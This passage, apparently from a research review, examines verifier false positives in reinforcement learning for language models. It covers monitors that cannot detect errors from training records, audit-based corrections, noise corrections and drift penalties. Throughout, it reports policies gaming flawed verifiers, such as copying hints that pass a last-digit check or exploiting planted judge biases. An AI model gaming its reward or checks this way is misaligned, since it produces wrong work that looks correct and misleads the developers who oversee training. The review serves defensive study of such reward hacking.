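The oracle reward in such a record can also be wrong. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used one language model to supply the reward and a stronger one to measure real quality. When the first model reasoned before giving its verdict, the policy learned to write outputs that both models wrongly rated highly. The policy reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark.

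### What rewards alone cannot reveal

An oracle reward requires information beyond the verifier's verdicts. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) ask whether a developer without such information could detect false positives from the training record alone. They assume that the verifier stays fixed and never rejects a correct output. Let p_G be the probability that the policy's output is correct and p_H the probability that it is a false positive. The average reward is then p = p_G + p_H, and the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is q = p_H / p.

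Since p_G = p(1 − q), the reward can rise while correctness falls. If p grows from 0.6 to 0.8 while q grows from 0.3 to 0.5, the share of correct outputs drops from 42% to 40%. In general, correctness is falling whenever

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

Moya and colleagues also derive when q grows. They treat training as gradient flow, an idealized process in which the parameters move continuously along the exact gradient of the average reward. For correct outputs, false positives and rejected outputs, let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probability of each group. Each gradient is the direction that makes its group more common most quickly. The share q grows if and only if

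(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative, and at fixed gradients it grows with q, so false positives can reinforce themselves. The first term depends on how the model represents the outputs, and is positive if the direction that favors correct outputs over rejected ones also favors false positives over correct outputs. In the simplest case, with one prompt, three possible outputs and a separate parameter for each, q grows exactly when the false positive is more common than the correct answer.

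Moya and colleagues compare two situations to show what a monitor can learn from the training record. Both have the same prompts, verifier and starting policy, but every accepted output is correct in the first, while some are false positives in the second. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so with the same random choices it produces the same outputs, rewards, gradients and parameters in both. A monitor that uses only this record must raise an alarm in both situations or in neither, so it is wrong in one of them.

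Even when false positives are known to exist, a monitor cannot reliably identify them from the record alone. For any accepted output, some assignment of correct and wrong labels fits the record but leads the monitor to mislabel that output with probability at least one half. No method can guarantee from the record alone that it will make false positives rarer without also making correct outputs rarer. If the false positives and the correct accepted outputs swapped labels, the record would be the same, but an update that had removed errors would now remove correct answers. Drift penalties have the same limitation because they depend only on the policy and the verifier.

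The result rules out a guarantee for every case, but a monitor can still succeed if it uses other information about the task. For example, anyone who reads "Thought Process:" can see that it does not answer a mathematics problem. For a quoting reward, the result implies that one cannot tell from a rising score whether the additional matches are useful. An exact search of the corpus would help detect collisions but not stock phrases.

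### Using audits to lower the error

An audit, in the sense that Moya and colleagues use, reveals whether one accepted output is really correct. They use audits to change the direction of training:

direction of training = g − λ P∇p_A,

where g is the gradient of the verifier's reward, p_A is the probability of the false positives that audits have found, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The projection P removes the part of the correction that points along g. The correction therefore does not change how fast the acceptance rate is growing at that moment. If it makes false positives less likely, it must make correct outputs more likely by the same amount.

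They prove that false positives become rarer and correct outputs more common under three main conditions. The audits must cover every false positive that the policy can produce, the verifier must not reject correct outputs, and the correction must outweigh the reward's pull toward false positives. If the correction stays strong enough over a whole period, then

q(t) ≤ q(0) e^(−λκt) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)),

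where D is an upper limit on the pull toward false positives and κ reflects how effectively the correction acts. For example, if D is 0.4 and λκ is 2, the limit on q approaches 5%. Partial coverage can be enough if suppressing the audited errors also suppresses the others.

Moya and colleagues first tested this on small simulated choice problems, where they could compute every probability. At the start, the verifier accepted two thirds of each policy's outputs. Without a correction, reward and correctness both rose when 10% of the accepted outputs were initially wrong. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell throughout. Changing only the rejected outputs could also affect whether correctness fell. With the audit correction, false positives became rarer and correct outputs more common.

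They then trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. If the rules turn 1 into 12 and 2 into 21, the input 122112 becomes 122121121221. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right but whose beginning was wrong, so copying the hint earned the full reward. Supervised fine-tuning had already taught the model to solve the task, to copy the hint, and to make errors that the verifier would reject.

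Reinforcement learning then ran for 20 rounds of 16 outputs each. The "unprojected" correction in the table leaves out P. The figures are percentages of outputs on test prompts, averaged over five runs, except for the starting model, which all runs share.

| Training | Accepted outputs audited | Accepted | Correct | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
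| GRPO | none | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Unprojected correction | all | 99.7 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| Projected correction | all | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Unprojected correction | half | 99.1 | 97.2 | 1.9 |
| Projected correction | half | 99.1 | 93.9 | 5.2 |
| Unprojected correction | a quarter | 99.5 | 96.1 | 3.4 |
| Projected correction | a quarter | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |

The verifier accepted nearly everything after each kind of training, so its reward could not distinguish the model that was almost always wrong from the ones that were almost always right. With a quarter of the accepted outputs audited, the projected correction averaged only 72 audits per run. The correction can also provide a signal when the verifier accepts all eight answers to a prompt, where GRPO alone provides none.

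The projection made less difference than the theory might suggest. With full auditing, accuracy on a separate set of prompts reached 85.0% by round 5 with the projection, compared with 65.6% without it. But by the end, the unprojected correction did about as well at every level of auditing.

The runs with partial auditing matter most in practice, because a developer who can audit every accepted output could use the audit results as the reward. The experiment was an easy case because one dominant error worked on every prompt, the model already knew how to solve the task, and the audits contained no mistakes. A DeepSeekMath-sized run produces nine million outputs, so auditing a quarter of the accepted ones could require up to about two million labels. Nobody has tested whether a smaller share would be enough.

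### Correcting for known error rates

If a verifier's errors are random, a developer can correct for them without finding individual mistakes. Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two such corrections. Their backward correction replaces each reward with one that is right on average. El Mansouri and colleagues use the same idea and give the formula

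corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J, with J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

With a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, J is 0.7. An accepted answer then gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. Since correct answers pass 90% of the time and wrong answers 20%, their average rewards are 1 and 0. Individual rewards vary more as J shrinks. With a false-positive rate of 40% and a false-negative rate of 50%, J is 0.1, and the rewards are 6 for an accepted answer and −4 for a rejected one.

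The forward correction of Cai and colleagues needs only the false-negative rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, a developer can estimate this rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. When the verifier rejected correct answers because of their format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

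Standard GRPO cancels the backward correction, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation undoes any change of scale. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either drop the division or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that correct rewards would have had. With synthetic random errors and no division, the correction improved results in all 16 of their comparisons, by 0.5 to 15.5 points. It often recovered only part of the performance lost to the errors. With 30% false positives and 40% false negatives, it raised Qwen3-4B's score from 24.9% to 31.6%, far below the 52.2% the model reached without errors.

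They also tested real reward models with unknown error rates. To estimate the rates, they set aside a fifth of the training problems and altered half of the correct answers, for example by changing numbers. The correction raised accuracy in all eight comparisons, by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

Six of those eight gains may be no larger than the differences between runs. In one experiment, El Mansouri and colleagues corrected the rewards but divided by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards. By their algebra, this should match uncorrected GRPO, yet accuracy was 72.8% instead of 76.5%. They take the drop as evidence that the standard deviation also needs correcting. But if the methods are equivalent, the 3.7-point gap more likely reflects chance, and six of the eight gains are smaller than that.

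Subtracting the group's mean cancels the constant FPR in this correction and leaves only the division by J. The correction therefore multiplies all advantages in a group by the same positive number and never changes which answers training favors. It restores a signal that random errors have weakened, but it cannot reverse one that points the wrong way.

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction of Cai and colleagues on errors that push training in the wrong direction. They used wrong reference answers that a Qwen model had produced itself, so the policy tended to give the same answers. With half of the references wrong, the correction and four other changes to the algorithm did about as well as plain GRPO, and all of them stayed more than 3 points below training on correct references. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction failed even with the true error rates. A single overall rate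 doesn't show which prompts have a wrong reference.

The average reward was 149% higher when all the references were wrong, because the policy already tended to give those answers, so a high reward did not indicate that the references were correct. The remedy was to correct the references, which takes a lot of work. For their experiment on database queries, Zhu and Kang had one author propose a correction and another check it for each of 600 examples, and they changed 372.

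No published work tests either correction against an exploitable false positive. Both assume that error rates do not depend on the answer's content, but a trigger raises the false-positive rate as the policy learns to use it. An error-rate estimate based on altered correct answers would miss any trigger absent from those answers. If every answer in a group contains the trigger and passes, the backward correction gives them all the same reward, so their advantages remain zero.

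### Limiting the pressure

Weaker optimization gives a policy less opportunity to amplify a false positive. In the multiplication experiment, a lower learning rate greatly reduced the spread of the shared wrong string without noticeably lowering reward. Shorter training can also help. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted eight biases in judges. Gupta and Joshi report that policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. The safe number of steps therefore varies between verifiers, and a developer needs an independent measure of quality to know when to stop.

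A drift penalty also limits optimization pressure, by keeping the policy close to the starting model. Rad and colleagues recommend it for stability but warn that it cannot turn a misleading verifier into a useful one. It can also preserve mistakes that training would otherwise remove, which lowered accuracy by about 16 points in the multiplication experiment.

### Conflicts and costs

Limiting optimization pressure conflicts with correcting for random errors. Dividing the advantages by J strengthens the reward relative to the drift penalty, by a factor of 3.3 when J is 0.3. This restores the intended balance if the errors are random, but if some are exploitable, it also strengthens the reward for exploiting them. A developer would need to know which kind of error is present before applying the correction.

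Advice on how strict a verifier should be also conflicts, and Gupta and Joshi list this as an open disagreement. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend scoring too low rather than too high, and Plesner and colleagues recommend prioritizing precision, so that accepted answers are almost always correct. Rad and colleagues advise maximizing J, which counts false positives and false negatives equally, although they find that false positives often do more harm at the same J. A strict verifier gives the policy less to learn from, particularly on hard problems where correct answers are already rare. For a quoting reward, strictness could mean requiring longer matches, which would exclude more stock phrases but also more real quotations that differ slightly from the source.

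The most dependable measures require some of the resources that an approximate check was meant to save. An adaptive filter needs access to the full corpus, and an oracle reward needs a better verifier or human labels. Alternating with a correct verifier prevented collapse on the "python" trigger only when the correct verifier graded half of the steps. Rarity weights and length limits take almost no extra computation, but a policy can get around them, as the caption fragments show.
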